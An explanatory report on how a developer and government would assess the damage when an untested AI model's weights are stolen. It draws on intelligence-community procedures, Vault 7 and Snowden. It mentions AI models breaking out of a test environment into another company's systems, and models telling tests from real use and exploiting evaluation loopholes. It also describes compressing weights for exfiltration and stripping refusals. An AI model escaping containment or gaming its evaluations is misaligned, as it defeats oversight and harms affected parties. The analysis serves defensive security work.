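# Assessing the damage when an untested AI model is stolen

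## What nobody knows when an untested model is stolen

A thief can steal a copy of a new AI model before anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities or trained it to refuse harmful requests. The developer and its government then need a damage assessment, which is a structured estimate of what the thief took and how, who may have it now, and what harm may follow. They have to begin the assessment without knowing what the model can do.

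Someone who steals an AI model steals its weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight is the strength of the connection between two units. During training, the model works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake so that the model does slightly better next time. The research organisation RAND describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. No programmer writes the weights, and nobody can yet list a model's abilities by inspecting them.

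Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The result is a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone with those files and suitable computers can run the model or train it further without the developer's permission.

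### From pretraining to release

Developers usually build a new model in the same order, though they overlap steps and go back and forth between them. The first step is pretraining, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips train the model for weeks or months on an enormous amount of text, images and other data. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to behave.

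In post-training, the developer then trains the base model on selected examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from size alone.

Developers next run dangerous-capability evaluations, at least on models they plan to release to the public. These test whether the model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. The results help developers decide how strong to make safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and monitoring of what users do. Even a completed evaluation may not rule out a dangerous capability. In 2025 several companies released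 new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons.

A thief can steal a model before any of this happens. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from one moment in training, and a long run leaves many in storage. What the thief gets, and what the developer knows about it, depend a good deal on when the theft happens.

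| When the thief copies the weights | What the copy is | What the developer knows of its dangers | Safeguards in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During pretraining | A checkpoint of an unfinished base model | Little beyond the training records | Usually none |
| Just after pretraining | A complete base model | General test scores, perhaps | Usually none |
| During post-training | One of many checkpoints, with abilities still changing | Scattered early results | Some refusal training, perhaps |
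| During evaluation | A nearly final model, or a special version for testing | Results for some dangers and not others | Refusal training, unless the developer has reduced it for the tests |
| After release | The model that customers use | Full test results and a record of use | Refusal training |

The last column leaves out filters and monitoring because they usually run as separate software on the developer's servers, so a thief who takes only the weights doesn't get them. Refusal training is built into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that someone who obtains the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale.

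Some models never get to the end of the sequence because their developers don't plan to release them. Developers use these models for research or to help build other models, so the release decision that normally forces full testing never comes up. The clearest public example is a research prototype that was involved when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) called the prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it named in the incident, and had never meant to release it. CyberScoop reported that only a small number of staff used it. OpenAI afterwards committed to running its own safety benchmarks on unreleased models too, which suggests that such models had previously skipped at least some of the tests, though not all, since the break-out happened during a test of cyber abilities.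 "Untested" is therefore a matter of degree, and it is probably best to count a model as untested until it has been through the whole evaluation.

If a developer has not fully tested an internal model, its government is likely to know even less about it. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the most advanced American systems are unreleased, including future products in testing and specialised models that speed up AI research. These attract Chinese state hackers, who could put them to military use or get around American controls on chip exports by using them to train smaller, cheaper models. The article warns that the hackers could end up with a better picture of American AI than American security officials have, and that officials might learn a powerful model exists only after someone has stolen it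 and used it against them.

The article predates the White House's AI Action Plan and offers no case in which this has happened, but its description of what could happen seems sound. Its main remedy is for government to learn about developers' internal models in advance, which is of limited help when a model is untested. Officials would know that the model exists and roughly what it is for, but even the developer might not yet know what it could do in the wrong hands. The thief has the same weights and can start testing them too, perhaps in the one area the thief cares about.

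### The four unknowns

Suppose a developer finds signs that someone has copied files out of its training systems. Four things are unclear at that point:

- **What did the thief take?** It might be a whole set of weights or a fragment, from an early checkpoint or a late one, with or without the code needed to run it.
- **What can the model do now?** This is the question that dangerous-capability evaluation would have answered, at least in part.
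- **What could the thief make it do?** Better tools and more computing time can draw more out of a model, and malicious fine-tuning, which is further training to remove refusals or raise harmful abilities, can change the model itself.
- **Who has it, and for what purpose?** Bengio and colleagues think the possible thieves range from amateur hackers to nation-states.

These questions are worth separating because the evidence for each comes from a different place. Computer logs may show which files left the network but not whether the model can help design a pathogen. A week of testing may reveal a lot about the model's abilities but nothing about who stole it. The answers also multiply rather than add, so a low value for one can greatly reduce the overall danger. A very capable model held by a group that cannot afford the computers to run it may be a smaller problem, for a while, than a mediocre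 one held by a competent group with a plan.

A thief could make a stolen model do more than it does now, which matters especially when the theft comes early. A base model may do poorly on a test simply because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. If much of the recent progress comes from post-training, a thief who can do post-training has room to improve the copy, so a low score on the day of the theft is weak reassurance.

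### How this differs from losing a released model

When a thief steals a model that is already on the market, the developer has results from tests before release and a record of what customers have done with the model, including those who tried to misuse it. Outsiders have often tested it too. The thief may also gain less, because anyone could already pay to use the model within limits, and the theft only removes those limits. Analysts use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a stolen copy adds to what the thief could already do with other models and tools. If the stolen model is unreleased and stronger than anything on sale, the thief had no such access before, and the developer has no record of how people use it.

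The developer of a released model knows much more about it than the developer of an untested one, but that knowledge is still imperfect. Records of use describe the model running behind filters and monitoring, while a stolen copy runs without them. Bengio and colleagues also warn that tests before release could miss a dangerous ability, because models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

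Unlike the victims of most thefts, the developer normally still has what was stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The developer can therefore run the missing tests after the theft, on weights identical to the ones the thief took. This retained copy is the main reason the uncertainty can shrink, but it helps only if the developer can work out which checkpoint was stolen and has not since deleted it to save space.

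The developer also can do nothing to the thief's copy. A company that serves a model from its own computers can correct a fault for every user at once, but it loses that ability once the weights are out. Bengio and colleagues note that when developers publish weights deliberately, hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users, but no one can recall the copies that people have already stored. The same is true of a stolen model, and the developer may not know where to look for it.

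The developer can keep learning about the model after the theft, but it cannot use that knowledge to fix the thief's copy. The knowledge only helps it decide whom to warn and what to defend. The two copies are identical on the day of the theft, but they may soon differ, because the thief may train the stolen copy further while the developer is still testing.

### The record of real cases

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. This does not rule out thefts that nobody noticed or that the victim kept quiet. It also does not show that the weights are safe, since they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

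No leading developer has publicly confirmed such a theft since then either. The nearest thing to a confirmed case happened at Fireworks AI, a hosting company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026. On October 6 the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. On October 24 attackers came in through an outside cloud provider, reached Fireworks's development machines and ran their own workload on them (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). On November 9 the company confirmed that, for a limited set of accounts, the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*).

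This modest case shows how slowly even the simplest unknown can clear up. According to 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese report *警惕AI資安風險*, the first notice reported that no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets had been detected. About five weeks passed between the discovery of the first intrusion and the public correction. The cause of the correction is also unclear. Claims Journal traces the affected models to the early October intrusion, which would make the first notice mistaken, while 林 puts more weight on the second break-in, which would make the notice merely out of date.

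The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. 林 translates it into Chinese as weights that are not whole, while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, translates it as weights that are not finished. Files with pieces missing may be useless, but an unfinished model is a checkpoint, which may work quite well. The public accounts don't establish whether the intruders took the weights or only gained access to them.

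There is more evidence about the thief's purpose. Investigators blamed the first intrusion on a well-known criminal group that works for money, and Fireworks linked its breaches to a wider wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Greig cites Google's investigators, who have seen such schemes run up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. A group in that business may have taken the weights only incidentally. Notion, a software company among the affected customers, used Fireworks partly to serve models whose weights anyone can download. If the incomplete models were adaptations of models like these, their theft would add little risk. None of the accounts describes what the models could do.

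Other incidents partly resemble the theft of a model. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation reproduces some of the original model's abilities in a new set of weights, so the original developer has no identical copy to test. The Cipher Brief lists two older cases. In 2023 a compromise of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of system design, and in 2024 a former Google employee faced criminal charges over AI trade secrets. These cases are evidence that people want such secrets and sometimes get them, but neither involved a known loss of weights.

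No developer has yet had to work out in public what a stolen, untested frontier model could do, so assessments still rely on analogies and near cases. The closest experience comes from governments that have lost other kinds of secrets.

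## How governments assess the damage from stolen secrets

American intelligence agencies have a written procedure for assessing the damage when someone steals or leaks their secrets, Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*. It is probably the best starting point for assessing a stolen model, although it does not legally cover most models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, issued the directive on June 27, 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. Edward Snowden had leaked National Security Agency files a year earlier. The directive was still on the office's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in 2026.

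### When an assessment starts and who runs it

The directive requires a damage assessment whenever an actual or suspected compromise of classified national intelligence may harm national security, so agencies don't need proof of a theft before they begin. That would matter for an AI model, since the first sign of theft may be only unusual traffic leaving a server. Agencies may also open an assessment when someone has lost, misused, altered or gained unauthorised access to such intelligence.

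If the intelligence came from one agency and affects only that agency, its head runs the damage assessment. Otherwise the agencies involved assess the damage together, and the Director of National Intelligence can put the National Counterintelligence Executive in charge. This official coordinated American efforts against foreign spying, and the role later passed to the head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. Everyone affected can check the draft for factual errors, and the assessors must not unduly interfere with a criminal investigation.

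Officials were arguing about who should do this work long before 2014. The National Security Agency's *Draft Guidelines for the Preparation of Damage Assessments* (1983), which commented on an earlier set of rules, recommended giving the job to the agency that had first classified the information rather than the one that had written the lost document. For example, a message from a military headquarters might rest on information from a national agency, and that agency would better understand the information's value. The NSA also wanted the organisation that suffered the breach to hand over everything it knew about the incident.

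The same problem could arise with a stolen model. If intruders take a model from a hosting company such as Fireworks AI, an assessor would need help from both the host, which has the computer logs, and the company that built the model, which knows how it was trained.

Besides a damage assessment, agencies may carry out an equity review. This establishes what information may be missing, who originated it, which agencies have a stake (an "equity") in it, and which programmes, operations or assets the loss may affect. The review contains no analysis or recommendations.

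For a stolen model, an equity review would identify the checkpoint, its owner, and others with a stake, such as agencies already using a related model. A developer could finish this review quickly, without testing the model, and still know nothing about how dangerous it is. Fireworks AI's public correction in November was roughly this kind of inventory.

### The first week and after

Directive 732 has no deadlines in days. Congress added some in December 2023 with 50 U.S.C. 3235a, a section of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. The section, *Notice and damage assessment with respect to significant unauthorized disclosure or compromise*, does not define "significant". Once the Director of National Intelligence learns of such a loss, the timetable is:

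- **Within 7 days:** The Director notifies the congressional intelligence committees, even if the loss is only potential. If it is actual, the Director or the head of the agency that suffered it must also start a damage assessment under Directive 732.
- **Within 30 days of that start:** The Director briefs the committees on the lost material and the progress of the assessment, and gives them copies of the material.
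- **Every 90 days after that, or when the committees ask:** The Director briefs them again, until the assessment is complete.

The first briefing can therefore come as late as day 37 and the second as late as day 127. The law sets no deadline for finishing the final assessment, which the Director sends to the committees as soon as practicable once it is complete.

The first notice must include an initial appraisal of the actual or potential damage, the facts of the case, and a summary of the lost intelligence. This is feasible for documents because analysts can read them and each one carries a classification marking, which officials assigned before the loss and which provides a rough first appraisal of the damage. Officials mark information Top Secret if they expect that its disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and Secret if they expect serious damage.

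Nobody has made a comparable judgement about an untested model. The nearest equivalent is a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires stronger protections. But a developer normally finds out whether a model has reached a threshold by running the tests that are missing here. An honest assessment in the first week would probably have to give a wide range and list the tests that could narrow it. The wording of the law seems to allow this, because it covers potential as well as actual damage.

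Other parts of the timetable suit a model less well. Giving the committees a copy of the weights would create one more copy to guard, and their staff would learn little by opening the files. The 90-day interval also looks too long, because a thief can spend that time training a stolen model, while the information in a stolen document stays the same. The CIA hacking tools in the Vault 7 leak are a closer comparison than documents, since a thief can also run and modify the tools.

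### The ten elements, applied to an untested model

Directive 732 requires every damage assessment to include ten things. The table shows what assessors could write for each one when the stolen model is one that nobody has tested.

| Required element | What assessors could write | Does it depend on the missing tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the thief compromised | Which checkpoint, code and data are affected, but not what the model can do | Partly |
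| 2. The circumstances | How and when the thief got in and copied the files | No |
| 3. The impact of the loss | The amount of data and the length of the breach, but not how much they matter | Yes |
| 4. An estimate of actual or potential damage to national security | A wide range | Yes |
| 5. Any foreign involvement, and the methods of foreign spies | Whatever investigators can learn about the thief | No |
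| 6. Systemic weaknesses in security, staffing and other functions | The faults that let the thief in | No |
| 7. The likelihood and consequences of further disclosure | A view of whether the thief will share the model, but not of what would follow | Yes, for the consequences |
| 8. Areas where more damage may occur without corrective action | Security faults that remain open, but not which outside targets most need protection | Partly |
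| 9. Recommendations to prevent a repeat, when appropriate | Changes to the developer's security | No |
| 10. A summary of findings | A summary with the same gaps as the rest | Partly |

Without testing the model, investigators can describe the break-in, look for foreign involvement and find the security weaknesses, much as they would after any other theft.

To choose a response, officials most need to know the impact, the damage and the consequences of further spread, all of which depend on what the model can do. A report without these could have most of its headings filled in and still be little help in deciding whether to warn, for example, power companies or firms that sell synthetic DNA.

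The directive's measures of impact are the classification level, the amount of information, the length of the compromise, the range of organisations with a stake, and the lifetime of the systems or operations involved. These measures are closely fitted to documents and programmes. An untested commercial model has no classification level. Amount is also a poor guide for a model, because although ten thousand stolen reports are usually worse than ten, most of a model's weights may be of little use without the rest.

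The idea that a secret has a limited lifetime applies better to stolen models. Secrets about a weapon lose much of their value when the military retires it, and the added risk from a stolen model falls once anyone can download an equally capable one. Assessors could therefore ask how long the thief's advantage is likely to last, though they would still need to know what that advantage was.

Further disclosure probably deserves more weight for a model than for most documents. A foreign government that steals a war plan has good reason to keep it secret, and a stranger who saw the plan might have no use for it. Many more people could use a capable model, and a single upload could make it available to all of them.

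### Why the procedure does not cover most models

The procedure in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive applies only to classified national intelligence. A model that a private company builds for its own business is ordinarily not classified, because Executive Order 13526, one of the directive's legal foundations, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. Even a classified model might fall outside the procedure if it had nothing to do with intelligence. For other kinds of loss, each department's own policies take precedence under the directive.

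In an August 2025 notice, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center clarified that its damage assessment records are not limited to espionage and crime. The records still concern classified information, according to PolicyRisk's *Intelligence Office Tracks National-Security Damage From Classified Leaks* (2025).

Some stolen models would probably qualify for a government damage assessment. For example, if an intelligence agency trained its own version of a commercial model on secret reports, the resulting weights would presumably be classified. The developer's original model would not qualify, even if it was just as capable.

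The theft of a company's untested model would not automatically start a national damage assessment. Officials could choose to conduct one, and very likely would for a leading model. But they would have no deadline for starting, no designated lead agency and no agreed list of what to cover. Nor could they use this procedure to demand the developer's copy of the model. State and European laws require some developers to report serious incidents, but a duty to report a theft does not oblige anyone to assess the damage.

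### How the Defense Department assesses contractors' losses

The Defense Department has a separate procedure for private contractors that hold unclassified technical data, such as engineering drawings and source code, that could help an adversary. *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a contractor that discovers an intrusion affecting such data to look for evidence of what was compromised and report to the department within 72 hours. The contractor must also keep exact images of the affected systems, and its network monitoring records, for at least 90 days so that the department can request them.

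The Department of Defense's *Guidance to Stakeholders for Implementing Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement Clause 252.204-7012* (2015) describes how the department assesses the loss. Specialised Damage Assessment Management Offices and the part of the department that ordered the work decide together whether they need to see the lost data. If they do, the contractor sends a copy of the files on a clean hard drive, or an image of the whole system if that is more practical. The office loads and indexes the files. Engineers, scientists, intelligence staff and military operations staff who know the subject then judge what the loss means. The office writes a full report, classified if necessary, and an unclassified summary.

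Much of this would work for a stolen model. A contractor that lacks some facts after 72 hours reports what it has and sends updates later, so it cannot use uncertainty as a reason to wait. Assessors work from the contractor's copy of the stolen data, and they could work from a developer's retained copy of a model in much the same way. A 90-day preservation rule would temporarily stop a developer from deleting the crucial checkpoint.

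The main practical difference is that experts can assess a drawing by reading it, but they have to run a model. That takes specialised chips, testing software and people who know how to bring out the model's abilities. An office that received only the weights might need considerable help from the developer to begin.

The procedure also has limits that would exclude many AI thefts. The Department of Defense assesses the damage only if it chooses to. *DoD damage assessment activities* requires officials to check first that the contract contains the relevant cybersecurity clause. If it doesn't, the assessment may count as a change to the contract. The department has a similar check for cloud-computing contracts.

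The information must also need protection under law, regulation or government policy, and it must be connected to the contract, meaning that either the department supplied and identified it or the contractor developed, received, used or stored it while doing the work. A version of a model built for the military might meet both tests. A general-purpose model built for ordinary customers probably would not, even if the department paid to use it.

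The Code of Federal Regulations defines this kind of damage assessment by the effect on defence programmes, defence research and the ability to fight wars. If a stolen model's main danger was that it could help a novice make a pathogen, most potential victims would be civilians. An assessment confined to that definition could then miss most of the damage.

### Whether newer measures fill the gap

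No published US federal order or agreement appears to require a damage assessment after the theft of a private AI model. The main order on AI security is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks that the order gives to federal agencies, none of which is an assessment after a theft. The tasks include setting up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and a voluntary review that gives the government 30 days to examine a model before its developer shares it with other trusted partners.

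The review could still help if a theft happened later, because officials would already have some results. It would help much less with a checkpoint stolen during training or a model the developer never intended to share.

The order also requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to come under the voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. After a theft, agencies might be able to run the same measurements on the copy the developer still has, which would help them estimate part of the damage. The measurements would not cover biological or chemical weapons.

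If a thief stole a model's weights and the NSA's classified findings about the model, Directive 732 might require an assessment of the loss of the findings but not of the weights.

Another set of agreements covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyberattacks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models for national security risks before release. The centre would be an obvious candidate to help test a stolen model, but these agreements, too, concern models on their way to release.

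Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which deals with theft more directly. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that it tells agencies to guard leading models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries. The FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*. The Congressional Research Service adds that cooperation could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. Having these relationships in place would save time after a theft, when officials would otherwise have to find the right people at the company and agree on how to get access to the model. But the published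 accounts describe help with preventing thefts and no procedure for assessing one.

The government may have arrangements that the public doesn't know about. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The government has also acted on a particular model without a standing procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The government could presumably improvise a damage assessment too, but it would have to decide who was in charge and what access they needed while the thief was already at work.

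Congress could make the process automatic, and it has already been considering AI and the theft of technology. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) reported the same month that the committee had approved an annual intelligence bill with AI and counterintelligence among its priorities. In late August, a broader AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee to debate and amend it, and one congressman was pushing for a September session (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

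A bill of either kind could extend the existing procedure to certain private models, for instance by naming a lead agency and setting a seven-day deadline that starts when a developer reports a theft. Congress would have to accept that a company's loss can harm the nation even when nothing classified is involved. On November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

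## Finding out what was taken

The first step is to work out which files the thief copied. Until investigators know this, any estimate of harm has to cover everything the thief could have reached.

### What each answer changes

Investigators most need to establish which checkpoint was stolen. One from the first weeks of pretraining may be weaker than models that anyone can download, while one from the end of post-training may be stronger than any model on sale. The developer has only one model to test if investigators can identify the exact file, but if they can only narrow the choice to a dozen, it has to test several or assume that the thief has the most capable. The latest checkpoint is usually the best guess for the most capable, but not always, because post-training can improve a model at some tasks and make it worse at others.

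Investigators also need to know whether the copy is complete, because developers normally split a large model's weights across many files. The model calculates layer by layer, so a thief with half the files has only half the calculation. But further training might repair a small gap. Investigators therefore shouldn't lower their estimate of harm much for an incomplete copy until they know how much is missing.

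A thief may also compress the weights before sending them out, which makes the copy less exact. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small open model to a sixteenth of its size, then restored it with a little further training. Its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 1.6%. They estimate that thieves could compress models by 16 to 100 times with little loss. The higher figures are based mainly on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than tests of what the restored models could do.

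Compression probably reduces the harm modestly. The thief needs time, chips and some skill to restore the model, and the result may be slightly weaker than the original. If so, tests on the developer's own copy would somewhat overstate what the thief's copy could do at first.

Other files can matter nearly as much as the weights:

| What else left | What it gives the thief | What it changes in the estimate |
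|---|---|---|
| Training code and settings | A way to continue the training much as the developer would have | Raises what the thief could make the model do, especially from an early checkpoint |
| Software that runs the model | A working system without the effort of rebuilding one | Shortens the time before harm could begin |
| Internal test results | A guide to what the model is good at | Makes it likelier that the thief finds a dangerous use quickly |
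| A version with refusals reduced for testing | A model that already answers harmful requests | Removes a step that would have taken the thief some work |
| Other checkpoints | A choice of versions for different purposes | Adds to the number of models the developer has to test |

How much each item matters depends on who took it. A government with its own AI laboratory could probably rebuild the software that runs the model, and might value the training code more because it could improve its own models. A small criminal group might be unable to use the model without the software that runs it, at least if the model's design was unusual. If the thief took only code or test results, the developer has lost valuable secrets, but the thief would still have to pay to train a model.

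### The evidence and its gaps

Access logs are the natural place to start, since they can record which account opened which file and when. But a developer's own training and testing jobs read checkpoints all the time, so a thief's reads through a stolen account may look routine. A storage log may also show that an account read a file but not where the data went next.

Investigators can compare the size of the model's weights with the volume of data that left the network. Two terabytes going to an unfamiliar address in one night would be hard to miss, but the same model is 125 gigabytes when compressed by a factor of 16, and 20 gigabytes when compressed by a factor of 100. Even if too little data left for a full-size copy, a compressed copy could still have been stolen. Network records also won't show whether an insider carried the weights out on a drive.

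Records of credential use show which accounts the intruder controlled, and therefore which files they could have opened. Those files are the outer limit on the loss. Investigators have to extend that limit whenever they find that the intruder used one stolen password to get another.

Sometimes a copy of a stolen model turns up. Researchers have developed ways to "fingerprint" a model so that they can recognise it even after someone has trained it further. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares how models transform information from layer to layer, and reports that modified copies stay close to the model they came from. In one public accusation based on fingerprints, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) presents evidence that a model called Pangu Pro MoE may derive from Qwen-2.5 14B. Anyone can download Qwen-2.5 14B, so even a correct match would not show that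 someone had stolen its weights. A match with an unreleased model would be much stronger evidence of theft.

A match may still not show which checkpoint was stolen. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint that uses only a model's outputs, which helps when investigators can query a suspect model but cannot get its files. Its similarity scores followed the known relationships among 32 models, but outputs could not reliably establish exactly where a model came from. Models that share training data may resemble each other without sharing weights. Brown and colleagues favour hiding a forensic watermark in the weights before any theft, which they found cheap and reasonably robust. If every stored copy had a different watermark, the one in a recovered model could identify which copy leaked.

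This kind of evidence depends on the thief using the model where other people can see it. A criminal group selling access might do that, but an intelligence service has little reason to.

### What "no evidence of theft" is worth

A company that reports finding no evidence of theft may have searched excellent records or almost none, so the value of that finding depends on how likely the records were to reveal a theft. Suppose investigators start with a probability *p* that the intruder copied the weights, and the records had a probability *d* of revealing any copying. If innocent activity never looks like theft, the probability of copying after they find nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

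If the probability of theft is 50% before the search and the company's records would reveal a theft 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If the records would reveal a theft only 20% of the time, the probability is still about 44%. In both cases, the company could truthfully say that it found no evidence of theft.

Logs are often incomplete for ordinary reasons. A company may never have turned on detailed logging for its research machines, or it may delete records after a month to save space. If the intruder arrived three months ago, the most important records may be gone. An intruder with administrator access may also be able to alter or erase logs.

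A long stay gives defenders more chances to notice an intruder. Brown and colleagues model this by giving the defender a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance were 1%, a thief who needed 100 days to send out the weights would escape notice about 37% of the time. With 16-fold compression, the transfer would take just over six days and escape notice about 94% of the time. The real chance of detection is unknown and surely varies from day to day. But investigators who learn that an intruder went unnoticed for months have good reason to doubt that the same monitoring would have caught a transfer.

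### The CIA's estimate for Vault 7

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained a collection of CIA hacking tools known as Vault 7. Seven months later, the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of information in spring 2016. A range that wide would not show whether a thief had taken a full-size copy of a two-terabyte model, because the low figure is less than one copy and the high figure is enough for 17.

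The range was so wide because the CIA had not properly monitored the network where its staff developed the tools. The network had no user activity monitoring, which records what people do on a system, and no robust way to audit its servers. Staff shared administrator passwords and had indefinite access to old data, and the network lacked effective controls on removable drives. Yet it was officially accredited and met all of the agency's requirements at the time. An AI developer could likewise pass a security audit and still lack the records it would need after a theft.

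The CIA learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year after the theft. The task force admitted that if the thief had been working for a foreign state and nobody had published the data, the CIA "might still be unaware of the loss". The task force thought the same was true for the vast majority of data on similar CIA systems. This is the strongest official evidence that data may have been stolen even if the logs show no sign of it. A state that stole an untested model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

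Without good records, the task force relied on what it called "educated assumptions". It had moderate confidence, for example, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools. It gave three reasons:

- The folder had better protection than the rest of the network.
- WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer and more easily used ones were in the folder.
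- The folder held several terabytes, which made it harder to export.

This reasoning was sensible for the CIA, but the last two points would be weaker for a stolen model. Thieves may be able to compress a model heavily, and a thief who never publishes anything gives investigators no such clues. Even WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive.

The public knows about these findings because of a court case. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, says he obtained redacted excerpts of the report from the Justice Department after it was introduced as evidence. Other assessments may have had equally wide ranges that nobody outside government has seen.

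### The files Edward Snowden touched

The investigators who assessed Snowden's leaks could retrace much of where he had been on classified networks, but they could not tell which files he had copied.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which provides intelligence to the US military, set up a task force in July 2013 to find and assess the military material he had compromised. Its initial assessment that December called the scope of the compromised knowledge about American intelligence capabilities "staggering". The government has withheld most of the document, so outsiders have learned about its method from officials.

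According to The Daily Beast's *Snowden Keeps Outwitting U.S. Spies* (2014), investigators based the assessment on the assumptions that Snowden had copied data from every network he had scanned and that the files had reached or would reach America's adversaries. The agency's director, Michael Flynn, told Congress, "everything that he touched, we assume that he took". An official who knew the findings said that Snowden had little time before someone might detect him, so investigators assumed he had packed up the files and left.

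Within months, officials thought they had overestimated the theft. In a June 2014 interview (*Snowden's impact being reassessed*, Lawrence Journal-World), Director of National Intelligence James Clapper said that Snowden apparently couldn't download a lot of what he had looked at, though he still called the damage profound. Investigators had pieced together a replica of the secret files as they stood at the time, and lowered their estimate from 1.77 million documents to about 1.5 million. They also backed away from their worst fear, that Snowden had compromised the networks the military uses for command and control.

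Of the remaining documents, officials were certain only about the 300 or so that news organisations had published. They believed that journalists had received another 200,000, but did not know where the rest were or whether anyone had them.

The government never agreed on how much of this to assess. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) found that the Defense Department had reviewed all 1.5 million documents to determine the maximum possible damage, while the intelligence agencies had assessed only a small subset and did not plan to assess most of the rest. Three years after the leaks, the full scope of the damage was still unknown.

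Critics objected to how officials used the worst case. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received files from Snowden, wrote in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee’s Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* that the most senior intelligence officials could only guess how many documents he had taken. The head of the NSA had spoken only of what Snowden touched and "may have downloaded", but the House Intelligence Committee's review stated as fact that he had removed more than 1.5 million documents. The committee's press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), however, called the figure an estimate.

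A second objection came from emptywheel's *Why Can’t Jason Leopold Have the Information Mike Rogers Already Leaked*, a post on a national security blog, which argued that the "damage" in the military's assessment seemed to be harm that might follow if the files got out rather than harm that had already happened. It conceded that the redactions made this hard to check. The House committee did cite massive damage from the documents that had appeared in the media, but most of its examples remain classified.

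Bruce Schneier, a security expert whom one of the journalists had consulted about the files, told The Daily Beast that the assumption was prudent because some documents could reach a foreign government. He added that strong encryption might stop that government from reading them.

Assuming the worst seems reasonable when deciding what to protect. If an enemy may have a war plan, changing the plan could save lives even if the enemy turns out not to have it. The assumption is much less suitable for measuring what was stolen, and the resulting number misleads people when officials repeat it without stating the assumption.

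After a model theft, the developer would be safer keeping two lists, one of the files investigators know were taken and one of the files the intruder could have copied. It could use the second, longer list to decide what to test and whom to warn quietly, and the first to say what it had lost. It would need to revise both, as the American government did in 2014.

### How long reconstruction took at OpenAI

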